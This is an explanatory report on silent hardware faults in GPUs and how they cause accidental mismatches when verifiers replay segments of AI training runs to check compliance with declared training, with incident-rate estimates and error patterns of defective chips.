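# Silent hardware faults and the checking of AI training runs by replay

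## What a silent hardware fault is and how it disturbs a replay check

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result from computer hardware that triggers no error or crash, so the program continues to use it. SDC is rare on any one processor, but it happens regularly when companies train large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) for weeks or months. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate that SDC occurred once every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

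Outsiders may want to check such a training run. The trainer, the party that ran it, declares which data, code and settings produced the model. A verifier can test this declaration by replay, which means recomputing parts of the run and comparing the results with the trainer's. Proposals for international agreements on AI rely on replay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes re-running parts of declared workloads in a data center that all parties trust, as one way to account for what a country's chips have been doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes replay for confirming that training took place as declared. Replay depends on the same computation giving the same result twice, and SDC can prevent that even when the trainer's declaration is honest.

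### Wrong results without an error message

Most software assumes that a processor either works or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls this the fail-stop assumption and reports computational errors that factory tests had not caught. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the outcomes of a hardware fault using the scheme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware. A fault is benign if the program's output stays right. It is corrected if a protective circuit finds and repairs the damage, and detected but unrecoverable if a circuit flags the damage but cannot repair it. In the remaining case, silent data corruption (SDC), the output is wrong and no circuit has flagged anything. Crashes and hangs are visible failures, which delay training, but the trainer knows about them and can restart from a saved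 copy.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which a processor multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5, with no error in the event logs. It also describes a real case from a Facebook data center. One core of one processor always computed the integer part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, yet gave the correct 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. A decompression program used this function to work out file sizes and skipped any file of size zero, so files went missing from a database without any error in the machine's system logs.

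### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

A transient fault is a one-off disturbance in a healthy chip. For example, a particle of cosmic radiation strikes a circuit and flips a bit, but the next computation is correct. A permanent fault is lasting damage caused by a manufacturing defect that testing missed, a weak structure that fails early in use, or wear. The simplest kind is the stuck-at fault, in which one point of the circuit stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the input. Even this fault corrupts only some results, because a wire stuck at 0 causes no error when the correct value is 0.

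An intermittent fault also has a lasting physical cause, but it appears only under certain conditions. In one mechanism that Tyagi and colleagues describe, a degraded transistor or connection passes its signal slightly late, and at some voltages or clock frequencies the circuit stores the value before the signal arrives.

Sources use "permanent", "intermittent" and "transient" differently. Tyagi and colleagues count intermittent faults as permanent because the defect itself lasts. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of production training at ByteDance, also classes every incident it detected as permanent, since each recurred on the same GPU, although none of these GPUs failed on every run. The time between recurrences ranged from seconds to days. One GPU passed all offline tests after a reboot and showed the same fault a month later. Meta (2025)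 uses "transient" for faults that depend on load or heat, which most other sources would call intermittent.

Whether a fault lasts matters most for replay. A defective chip is a processor with a lasting fault that produces SDC some or all of the time. Its occurrence rate is the share of identical replays on that chip in which the error appears. One defective chip can cause several incidents, or detected occurrences of SDC, in a run. A transient fault leaves nothing in the hardware to examine, and repeating the computation on the same chip gives the right answer.

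### What error-correcting memory covers

Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few check bits beside each word of data and tests them when it reads the word back. The standard scheme corrects one flipped bit and detects two. NVIDIA lists single-bit error correction among the memory protections of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Errors that flip three or more bits at once can still go undetected. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, which used neutron beams to provoke memory errors, proposes codes that would cut the risk of SDC by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the standard scheme.

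The larger gap lies outside memory. ECC protects a value between the moment of writing and the moment of reading, and has no bearing on whether the value was right to begin with. If a multiplier returns 5 for 2 times 3, the memory computes check bits for 5, and every later read passes. Much of the arithmetic and control logic has no comparable protection, and neither do many of the pipeline registers, the small stores that carry half-finished results from one clock cycle to the next. Tung and colleagues simulated lasting faults in a model of a data-center GPU whose caches and memory had ECC. They counted about 25,000 cases of SDC against 28,000 hangs and detected errors, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect were silent. (These are faults that the researchers planted, and the share in the field may differ.)

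Production experience supports this. Lei and colleagues traced incidents to computation and to memory but found none that arose in communication between chips. They suggest that the communication system has several layers of checks while the compute paths have few. ECC can miss even the single-bit memory errors it should correct. In one of their cases, a stored number changed by one bit between two uses, and ECC did not respond.

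### How a replay check works

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the trainer computes a gradient, the direction and size of change that would reduce the model's error on a batch of data, and moves the weights slightly. Anyone with the same starting weights, data, code and settings can repeat the step.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this into a check in *Proof-of-Learning*. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs which data came in between. The verifier loads one saved state, repeats the steps to the next and accepts if the distance between the replayed weights and the saved ones stays under a tolerance. To save computation, the verifier replays only the stretches with the largest weight changes in each epoch (one full pass through the data), because the researchers reasoned that a forged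 log would show its breaks there. A fault that makes the weights jump in an honest run would therefore be more likely than most to fall in a stretch that the verifier replays.

Later schemes tend to use random draws. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed version, *SciCheck*, which also screens the statistics of a run's gradients. In their tests, most of its effectiveness came from the replay.

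1. The trainer divides the run into segments of equal length, 50 steps in the experiments. For each segment the trainer keeps a checkpoint at the start, the list of batches used, and the weights at the end. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and of the optimizer state, the running averages that many update rules carry from step to step.
2. At the end of each epoch the trainer publishes a commitment: a hash, or short digital fingerprint, that fixes the checkpoints without revealing them. A Merkle tree, which is a hash built up from other hashes, lets one short value cover the whole epoch.
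3. The verifier draws segments at random, ten in the experiments, from a source of randomness that did not exist when the trainer committed.
4. The trainer hands over the drawn segments. The verifier checks them against the commitment, restores each starting checkpoint and reruns the steps on the declared data.
5. The verifier compares the end weights.

For the comparison, let w be the committed weights at the start of the segment, w′ the committed weights at its end, and ŵ the weights that the replay reaches. The error is

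e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

the gap between the two end points as a share of the distance that the segment moved. An exact replay gives 0. The run passes if the largest error among the drawn segments stays below a tolerance δ.

The check needs a tolerance, δ, because GPU kernels (the routines a GPU runs, such as matrix multiplication) do not always give bit-for-bit identical results. The verifier replays segments of its own training run and sets δ to ten times the largest error it finds, with a minimum of 0.0001. For an image-classification network whose kernels varied a good deal, δ ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and the replay check still rejected 3% of honest runs.

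Alternatively, the verifier can require the replay to match the original run bit for bit. Training must then be deterministic, meaning that healthy hardware always gives identical results, and the verifier only needs to compare hashes. This test is stricter, and accidental faults disturb it most, because one altered bit in a single weight is enough to fail it.

Checking randomly drawn segments works well against large fabrications but poorly against isolated events. If a trainer fabricated a share s of the segments, the run passes k draws with a probability of at most (1 − s)^k. When a tenth of the run is fabricated, that is about 35% for ten draws, and it takes 29 draws to catch the run 95% of the time. In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a single tampered segment would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of being drawn, and the same odds apply to a segment damaged by one SDC. They tested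 only small models, with at most 500,000 weights, and did not implement the published commitments. The bound also holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed the whole run, because a trainer who has already seen all ten can fabricate the other segments without risk of detection.

### One wrong product in a training step

A toy model shows how a fault gets into a commitment. The model has a single weight w and predicts w·x for an input x. With a target y and the loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient is (w·x − y)·x. The weight starts at 2, and each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. Two data-parallel replicas, copies of the model trained in step on different data, process one example each. Replica A has x = 3 and y = 4, and replica B has x = 1 and y = 0. Replica A runs on a defective chip that returns 5 for 2 times 3.

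| Stage | Healthy hardware | One wrong product |
|---|---|---|
| Replica A: product w·x | 6 | 5 |
| Replica A: gradient | (6 − 4) × 3 = 6 | (5 − 4) × 3 = 3 |
| Replica B: gradient | (2 − 0) × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Average of the two gradients | 4 | 2.5 |
| New weight | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 |

After the averaging, both replicas hold 1.75. Comparing them would not reveal the error, because the healthy replica has taken in half of it. Meta describes chips in real clusters exchanging corrupted gradients as true values in the same way. Tyagi and colleagues distinguish errors in activations, the intermediate values that the run uses and then discards, from errors in the gradients of the weights, which directly update the model. The error in the toy example starts in an activation but still reaches the weight, because replica A computes its gradient from the wrong product.

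The trainer now saves 1.75 and publishes its hash in good faith. A verifier who replays the step on healthy hardware gets 1.6. The hashes of the two values bear no resemblance to each other, so comparing them shows that the weights differ but not by how much. The error by SciCheck's measure is 0.15 / 0.4, or 0.375. The image network's strictest tolerance, 0.05, would reject this run, and its loosest, 0.84, would accept it. In a real model, one wrong product is usually mixed with billions of correct ones, so the ratio can be far smaller.

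### Why the damage stays in one segment

Suppose each segment of the toy run is one step long and the hardware works properly in the second segment. Replica A now has x = 2 and y = 3, and replica B has x = 2 and y = 2. At the committed value of 1.75, the gradients are 1 and 3, their average is 2, and the trainer commits 1.55. The verifier can replay this segment alone, starting from 1.75, or replay the whole run from its first step.

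| Checkpoint | Committed by the trainer | Replay of that segment only | Replay of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| After segment 1 | 1.75 | 1.60 (mismatch) | 1.60 (mismatch) |
| After segment 2 | 1.55 | 1.55 (match) | 1.46 (mismatch) |

The replay of each segment starts from the checkpoint the trainer committed, even if it is corrupted. If an SDC corrupts the checkpoint at the end of segment 1, the replay of segment 1 does not match it. Both parties then start segment 2 from that corrupted checkpoint, so their results match again. A single SDC therefore causes a mismatch in only one segment, but a defective chip that stays in the cluster causes one in every segment where it returns an uncorrected wrong value that reaches the weights.

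Replaying the whole run takes as much compute as the training did and gives the verifier less information about where things went wrong than replaying individual segments. Once the two runs diverge, later checkpoints generally differ too, including those that the trainer computed correctly, so only the first mismatch is informative. But a match in a segment replay confirms only that the end of the segment follows from its start, not that the start was correct. A verifier who happened to select only segment 2 would miss the fault.

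All this assumes that each segment begins exactly where the previous one ended. SciCheck as published does not enforce that, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Baker and colleagues call splicing different runs together a "glue-ing" attack. They recommend running tests that need little compute on all segments, because random sampling would seldom catch the points where runs were spliced. For SciCheck, it would be enough to compare the committed hashes wherever two segments meet, and the last hash with the submitted model.

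### Four explanations of a mismatch

A replay can end in different weights because of ordinary numerical variation on healthy hardware. Computers round after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and two models of GPU may use different orders. Baker and colleagues warn that this variation may prevent a verifier from reproducing even an honest trainer's run, and that the parties must either control it or model it statistically.

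A mismatch can also come from a difference in software or configuration, such as a different library version, a wrong setting or a bug. Lei and colleagues found a case on healthy hardware that looked just like SDC. Their training framework read invalid input, a kernel wrote outside its assigned memory, and the recomputed values no longer matched the original ones.

Hardware faults can occur in either the trainer's or the verifier's cluster. A defective chip in the trainer's cluster puts a wrong value into the commitment, while one in the verifier's makes a correct commitment look wrong. SciCheck's tolerance offers little protection because the verifier sets it from the spread among its own honest replays. If the verifier's chips are healthy, that spread measures rounding noise, and an SDC can be far larger.

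The last explanation for a mismatch is a false declaration by the trainer. Nguyen and colleagues consider trainers who use forbidden data, tamper with gradients, or skip part of the training and fabricate the record. In their fabricated runs, the forger commits the same checkpoint as the start and end of each skipped segment, which gives an error of exactly 1. A cleverer forger could aim for a smaller error, and a bad enough chip could produce a large one, so the verifier cannot tell forgery from a faulty chip by the size of the error alone.

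One of the uses Jia and colleagues had in mind was training a model on many untrusted machines, where either hardware failure or malice could corrupt a worker. The model's owner can throw out a bad update without knowing which of the two caused it, but a verifier who has to decide whether a trainer lied needs to know the cause.

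## How many mismatches honest hardware will cause

A verifier can only judge a mismatch after working out how many an honest trainer would produce by accident. Companies that run large data centers have published counts of SDC since 2021, but their figures measure three different things:

- The share of defective chips is the number of chips with a lasting fault divided by the number of chips in the fleet.
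- The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the GPU-hours of operation. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.
- The occurrence rate shows how often a single defective chip errs in identical replays.

The verifier needs the incident rate, and the share of defective chips is a poor substitute for it. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with ten defective chips could have ten incidents a year or ten an hour, depending on how often those chips produce errors and how quickly the operator removes them.

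### Defective chips in large fleets

The earliest figures concern CPUs and are rough. Dixit and colleagues ran a library of tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and found hundreds of CPUs that gave wrong results. *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, describes "mercurial" cores at Google, which sometimes miscompute without warning. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reports Google's estimate of a few such cores per several thousand machines, and suggests that Google and Meta may have withheld exact numbers for business reasons.

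Wang and colleagues tested more than a million CPUs at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer. They found 3.61 defective CPUs per 10,000, and the manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor they report. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across chip designs, and newer designs did no better than older ones.

Google's newer figures are higher. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee et al., 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million cause SDC, regardless of chip type. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. These chips are among the roughly 5,000 per million whose manufacturing defects escaped the factory's tests, while the industry expects 500 or fewer. Google identified the chips that cause SDC by running long system-level tests on some of the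 chips it had marked for replacement.

Meta reports about one fault per thousand AI accelerators, compared with one per million for bit flips of the kind radiation causes. It does not state how many devices it tested or for how long. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs contains about 100 defective ones.

### Incidents in training runs

Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists the causes of all unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. SDC accounted for six of the 419 interruptions, or one every nine days. Over about 21.2 million GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours), that is one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The paper places SDC among the suspected hardware problems, so some of the six may have had another cause. The list would also omit any SDC that did not stop the job.

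*Gemini* (2023) gives Google's estimate of one SDC every week or two. Google did not publish the number of TPUs (tensor processing units, its own AI chips) in the run, so the estimate can't be converted into a rate per chip. At the Llama 3 rate, a cluster of about 10,000 to 21,000 chips would have an SDC that often.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a rate per training step for a later model family. Google's system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics, about 0.25% of all steps. Real hardware corruption caused 6% of these repeats, which is 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700.

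The most detailed count comes from ByteDance. Lei and colleagues ran AEGIS, which checks selected computations during training, for 35 million GPU-hours. It detected 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 led to a visible failure, such as an invalid loss value.

| Count | GPU-hours (millions) | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
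| Llama 3, interruptions only | 21.2 | 6 | 3.5 |
| AEGIS, whole deployment | 35 | 18 | 1.9 |
| AEGIS, first half | 17.5 | 13 | 1.3 |
| AEGIS, second half | 17.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| AEGIS, visible failures only | 35 | 3 | 11.7 |

The figures for the two AEGIS halves assume that ByteDance used equal GPU-hours in each. Lei and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the second half to the removal of faulty GPUs. A verifier should therefore expect more incidents from a trainer that has just begun screening its hardware than from one that has been doing so for months.

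All these rates are estimated from few incidents. Even if incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Llama 3 rate, based on six incidents, would run from one per 1.6 million to one per 9.6 million GPU-hours. For the AEGIS rate, based on 18, it would run from one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million.

Google's fleet data provide a separate estimate. Mitra and colleagues inserted checks into thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of their running time. Among chips already known to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or one per chip about every 1,100 hours (45 days). If one chip in a thousand is defective and produces wrong outputs at that rate, the fleet produces one per 1.1 million chip-hours. This is close to the AEGIS figure, but the calculation is crude because a few very bad chips could raise the average far above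 the median, and an operator who removes defective chips would lower the fleet's rate.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months next to SDC figures from Meta and Google, so the number could be mistaken for a count of SDC. It comes from a paper on ByteRobust, ByteDance's infrastructure for keeping training jobs running, and it counts incidents in which a job misbehaved but no error message named the cause. Software bugs and numerical instability can cause such incidents too, so not all of them are SDC. At the AEGIS rate, 6,096 SDC incidents would take about 12 billion GPU-hours, or more than five million GPUs running for three months without a break. The diagnosis system that Zheng and colleagues built had found 40 defective GPUs in total when they submitted their paper.

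### Why incidents cluster on a few chips

Incidents cluster because a defective chip can produce errors repeatedly. In the AEGIS deployment, 13 GPUs accounted for all 18 incidents. The average number of incidents per GPU is low partly because ByteDance removed faulty GPUs as it found them. If those 13 had stayed in service, they could have caused many more incidents.

Defective chips also vary widely in how often they produce errors. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had first exposed the defect and measured rates from 100% down to 0.000001%, or one replay in 100 million. Even for a single chip, the measured rate depends on what the tester replays. On one GPU that Lei and colleagues examined, one of 50 identical small training runs went wrong. When they ran the faulty matrix multiplication by itself, they estimated an error rate of about two in a billion.

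An average incident rate doesn't show these differences. Most honest trainers will have few affected segments, but one who unknowingly keeps using a GPU that fails often could have an error in nearly every segment.

### Why the counts are mostly too low

The statistics include only faults that the operator's method can detect. Fleet tests run a fixed set of programs, and many defective chips fail only on particular inputs. Zheng and colleagues report that, in ByteDance's experience, synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had already shown silent data corruption in training, and the diagnostics flagged only two. All eight had passed stress tests before joining the training cluster, so the easily detectable faults had already been screened out.

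Even within one company, the count can depend on the test method. Meta (2022) compared short tests that run alongside normal work with longer tests that run when a machine is free. Within 15 days, the short tests found 70% of the faults that the longer ones took about six months to find. Only the longer tests could detect the remaining 30%. Mitra and colleagues call their figures for the 11 platforms a lower bound and warn that a platform's low number may only reflect immature tests.

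Counts from training runs are also incomplete. AEGIS checked only a sample of computations to keep the slowdown to 0.86%, and it covered only the most important kernels. ByteDance found one more faulty GPU through other checks, and its error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not protect. Another GPU triggered six warnings within a month, but offline diagnostic tools could not reproduce a fault on it.

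Some mistakes inflate the counts instead. Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to the vendors for analysis, and the vendors find no fault in 36% of those. Mitra and colleagues attribute this partly to the vendors' difficulty in recreating production conditions. But Google also returns some healthy chips, because its engineers cannot always tell which chip in a group has failed. Such mistakes are probably fewer than the missed faults, because many defective GPUs pass standard tests.

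### When GPUs begin to fail

Testing the hardware before a run does not rule out SDC later in the run. Zheng and colleagues traced when each confirmed case at ByteDance first appeared:

| Time of first detected SDC | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of service | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Once a GPU began to produce silent data corruption, its error rate usually rose. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise to gradual wear, citing the vendor's analysis that sustained heavy computation slowly changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

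A fault that is detected late may have been present from the start, since a defective GPU may err only once in several months. Google's returned chips give better evidence of change over time. Mitra and colleagues report that 29% of the chips sent for analysis failed manufacturer's tests that they had previously passed. They attribute this to latent defects that worsen early in a chip's life rather than to ordinary aging at the end of it. For a verifier, either explanation means that a chip can pass its tests and then start to miscompute during the run.

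Other operators found their faults at different stages. Alibaba detected 90% of its defective CPUs before they entered production. On one of Google's server platforms, a few days of testing after installation found only 12% of the defective machines, a total that includes machines whose defects do not cause SDC. These shares depend heavily on how thoroughly each company tested at each stage, so they cannot show that CPUs fail earlier than GPUs or that Google's chips fail later than Alibaba's.

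The timing still matters for large new clusters. If 100 of 100,000 new GPUs eventually become defective and follow ByteDance's pattern, about 25 will show their first SDC within two months of deployment. Most of those first SDCs would occur during a long training run started straight after deployment.

### A run on 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a trainer uses 100,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 216 million GPU-hours, and commits a checkpoint every hour, which divides the run into 2,160 segments. The run would have about 61 incidents at the Llama 3 rate and about 111 at the AEGIS rate. If the incidents fall at random, between 3% and 5% of the segments would contain at least one. A verifier who replays 100 randomly chosen segments should expect three to five mismatches, even if the trainer has declared everything truthfully.

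For other runs, let r be the number of incidents per GPU-hour, g the GPU-hours in one segment and n the number of replays. Let c be the share of incidents that the trainer catches and undoes by returning to a clean checkpoint. The probability that an honest run shows no mismatch is

P = exp(−n · r · g · (1 − c)).

The expected number of mismatches is approximately n · r · g · (1 − c) when few segments contain an incident. With 100 replays and no incidents caught, the probability P of seeing no mismatch is 6% at the Llama 3 rate and 0.6% at the AEGIS rate. At these rates, a rule that allows no mismatch would fail at least 94% of honest trainers.

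Drawing fewer segments reduces accidental mismatches but makes cheating easier. Drawing 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a trainer who fabricated a tenth of the run, but 56% to 78% of honest runs would still show at least one accidental mismatch.

The next table shows how much the number of mismatches depends on the trainer's own fault detection. The first number in each cell uses the Llama 3 rate and the second uses the AEGIS rate.

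| Share of incidents caught and undone (c) | Expected mismatches in 100 replays | Honest runs with no mismatch in 10 replays | Honest runs with no mismatch in 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 / 5.0 | 75% / 60% | 6% / 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.4 / 2.5 | 87% / 77% | 24% / 8% |
| 90% | 0.3 / 0.5 | 97% / 95% | 75% / 60% |
| 99% | 0.03 / 0.05 | 99.7% / 99.5% | 97% / 95% |

For 95% of honest trainers to pass 100 replays without a mismatch, they would have to catch about 98% of incidents at the Llama 3 rate and 99% at the AEGIS rate. ByteDance caught at most 95%, since AEGIS detected 18 incidents and missed one that ByteDance later discovered. At one miss per 35 million GPU-hours, the example run would have about six uncaught incidents, and a quarter of honest trainers would still have at least one mismatch in 100 replays. That share would be higher if ByteDance overlooked other incidents.

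### What the example assumes

Setting c to zero in the example assumes that the trainer has no fault detection or ignores it. The published rates include only the incidents that Meta and ByteDance noticed, and a trainer who notices an incident can undo it before committing the next checkpoint. The errors that reach a verifier will therefore mostly be ones the trainer missed, and their number is unknown. The published rates are thus a poor guide to a trainer with good detection, though they are a reasonable starting point for one without it.

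The calculation also treats incidents as independent. Suppose one defective GPU stays in the cluster for the whole run and corrupts a result once every ten hours on average. That GPU alone would affect about 10% of the hourly segments, more than all the incidents in the example combined. If several of the 61 to 111 incidents fall in the same hour, they affect only one segment. If incidents cluster, more honest trainers would pass without any mismatch than the table shows, and a few would have very many.

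Two further assumptions are that every incident changes the committed weights and that the replay must match them bit for bit. Some errors disappear in later rounding, and a check with a tolerance would accept others. The rates come from particular GPUs and may not hold for newer hardware.

The count in *Gemini 2.5* somewhat supports this order of magnitude. Google did not publish how long a training step took. If each step took 10 seconds, an hour would contain 360 steps, and about 5% of hours would include a step with genuine corruption. If each took 20 seconds, about 3% of hours would. Google trained on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, so if the total was well below 100,000 chips, the rate per chip was higher than in the example.

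The estimate so far assumes that the verifier's hardware is perfect. Replaying 100 segments takes 10 million GPU-hours if the verifier uses the same kind of GPUs at the same speed. At the same incident rates, the verifier's cluster would add another three to five incidents, for a total of about six to ten mismatches. The trainer's fault detection doesn't reduce the number of mismatches caused by the verifier's hardware. The verifier can repeat each mismatching segment on different GPUs, but every repeat takes another 100,000 GPU-hours.

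Shorter segments reduce accidental mismatches from both the trainer's and the verifier's hardware, because the verifier replays fewer GPU-hours. If the trainer commits a checkpoint every ten minutes, 100 replays cover only 1.7 million GPU-hours and include, on average, 0.5 to 0.9 incidents on the trainer's hardware. The chance of catching a trainer who fabricated a tenth of the segments stays the same, because it depends only on how many segments the verifier draws. But the trainer has to store six times as many checkpoints, and a rule that allows no mismatches would still fail 38% to 58% of honest trainers who detect none of their incidents.

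## What the errors of a defective chip look like

When a replay does not match, the verifier can recompute the segment in smaller pieces until it finds the first wrong value. To judge whether a faulty chip produced that value, the verifier needs to know what faulty chips' errors look like. On the published evidence, a defective GPU tends to make errors in the same kernels and in a regular pattern of output positions, but the size and timing of those errors vary too widely to identify a hardware fault.

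The evidence is limited, and most of it comes from ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that ran production workloads, and the other 13 had interrupted real training jobs. Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines there. Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU's circuits, so they knew where each fault was. Studies of CPUs fill some of the gaps, though GPUs may behave differently.

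### Kernels and number formats

Zheng and colleagues recorded the kernel in which each of the 23 GPUs first produced a detected error. Four GPUs first failed in ordinary matrix multiplication, and another four in a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. Three first failed in FlashAttention, a routine that computes a model's attention layers in one go. The remaining twelve were split evenly among six other kernels, including normalization, averaging and a "scatter" routine that writes values to listed positions. Lei and colleagues found a similar spread in the eight machines they examined: three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in FlashAttention, one in normalization and one in memory.

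These counts are a poor guide to how often each circuit fails, because some errors are much easier to notice than others. In one ByteDance case, a wrong scatter result made two lists differ in length, and the job crashed. A slightly wrong matrix product would probably have gone unnoticed.

Zheng and colleagues then ran tests in six number formats on the four GPUs with matrix-multiplication faults. The GPUs' general-purpose cores handle FP32 and FP64, which store a number in 32 and 64 bits. Their tensor cores, which are circuits specialized for matrix operations, handle the other four.

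| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

All four GPUs gave correct results in BF16, the 16-bit format used for most matrix multiplications in language-model training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to establish this, and the fault that Lei and colleagues traced in most detail was in a BF16 operation.

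For a verifier, the error profile of the individual chip matters more than the average across defective chips. If the first wrong value comes from a BF16 kernel and the suspect GPU has shown errors only in FP32, the GPU's known defect is a weak explanation for the mismatch. The defect could still be the cause, because a short test can miss rare errors in BF16.

A single defect can also affect more than one kind of operation. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested suspect CPU servers at Google by running instructions twice within the same program and comparing the results. They detected 100 defective servers and identified the failing instructions on 93. On 44% of those 93, more than one type of instruction gave wrong results, and their error rates differed by up to a factor of a million. One kernel may therefore account for nearly all of a chip's errors, but the same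 defect can still cause a rare error in a different kernel.

### Position in the output

Lei and colleagues found the clearest pattern on a GPU that failed in matrix multiplication. The output was a table of 768 by 2,048 numbers. The wrong numbers mostly came in runs of four, and the runs recurred at regular intervals in both directions.

The researchers suspected a single execution unit, one of the many identical blocks that share the GPU's work. They added an instruction that reads the number of the unit computing each element, and it consistently returned 94 for the incorrect elements. Unit 94 gave correct results on the same inputs when they used its vector circuits instead of its matrix circuits. They traced a matrix-multiplication fault on another machine to unit 81.

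One would expect a single bad unit to produce errors in a regular grid. A GPU divides a large output matrix into tiles and assigns them to its units in a regular order, so each unit's tiles are evenly spaced.

The simulation by Tung and colleagues supports this. Their model represents individual logic gates and includes two of the GPU's multiprocessors (its main compute blocks). They planted one stuck-at fault at a time and ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and the wrong results often recurred at fixed intervals within such a group:

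- every 16 addresses for faults in the tensor cores
- every 4 addresses for faults in the arithmetic units, when the program used FP32
- every 2 addresses for faults in one of the control circuits, when the program used FP32 or FP16.

Tung and colleagues suggest that the intervals arise because groups of threads share circuits, so one fault affects several outputs. The exact spacing may differ on other GPU models.

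Ordinary rounding differences normally spread over the whole output, so a grid of wrong values among otherwise identical ones is good evidence of a hardware fault. The evidence is stronger if the errors recur on the same GPU, as they did in every incident that Lei and colleagues detected. The verifier has to look at the kernel's output to see this pattern, because it is no longer visible in the weights at the end of a segment.

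On CPUs, errors can even recur at the same bit positions within a number. Wang and colleagues took each pairing of a faulty CPU with a test it failed and compared the wrong results with the right ones bit by bit. In many pairings the same bits flipped repeatedly, and in some more than 90% of the wrong results followed such a pattern. Nobody has published a comparable count for real GPUs.

Where errors appear does not always reveal which component is broken. Vavelidou and colleagues describe a server that only one of Google's standard tests had flagged, a test of vector instructions. Their own checks found errors in other instructions too, so the flagged test was not enough to conclude that the vector unit was broken. They warn that software tests cannot establish which circuit is defective. Lei and colleagues had better grounds for their conclusion because they read the unit's number directly.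 A verifier doesn't need to identify the circuit, as long as the same GPU makes the same kind of error in the same kernel again.

### Size of the errors

The size of the error is much less useful. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs with inputs of different magnitudes and compared every result with the correct one. The GPUs are labelled P, Q and R to distinguish this experiment from the one on number formats.

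| GPU | Inputs that gave wrong FP32 results | Order of size of the FP32 error | FP64 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | all ranges tested | 0.1 | – |
| Q | certain ranges only | under 0.001 | under 1% wrong |
| R | all ranges tested | 10,000 | all wrong, and 50 times slower than normal |

Errors as small as GPU Q's can disappear when later steps add up or round the values, but errors like GPU R's are easy to notice.

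One chip can also produce very different errors from the same inputs. On another GPU, Lei and colleagues repeated a single matrix multiplication about 920,000 times. At one position the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. When the GPU got it wrong, it returned a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity.

Tung and colleagues classified the wrong values produced in their simulation, about 600 million in all. Of these, 50.68% were zeros in place of the right number, 48.31% were ordinary numbers with some bits flipped, and only 1.01% were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result). Training software often checks for NaN and infinity because they are easy to detect, but on these figures that check would miss nearly all the wrong values.

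The share of zeros may not carry over to real training. Many of the zeros came from faults in control circuits that stopped a computation from writing its result, so the memory kept the zeros it held at the start of the simulation. In a real run, the same fault might leave a number from an earlier computation. The percentages also count wrong values rather than faults, so a few control faults can dominate the total. A control fault often corrupted 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output, while a fault in an arithmetic unit usually affected far less.

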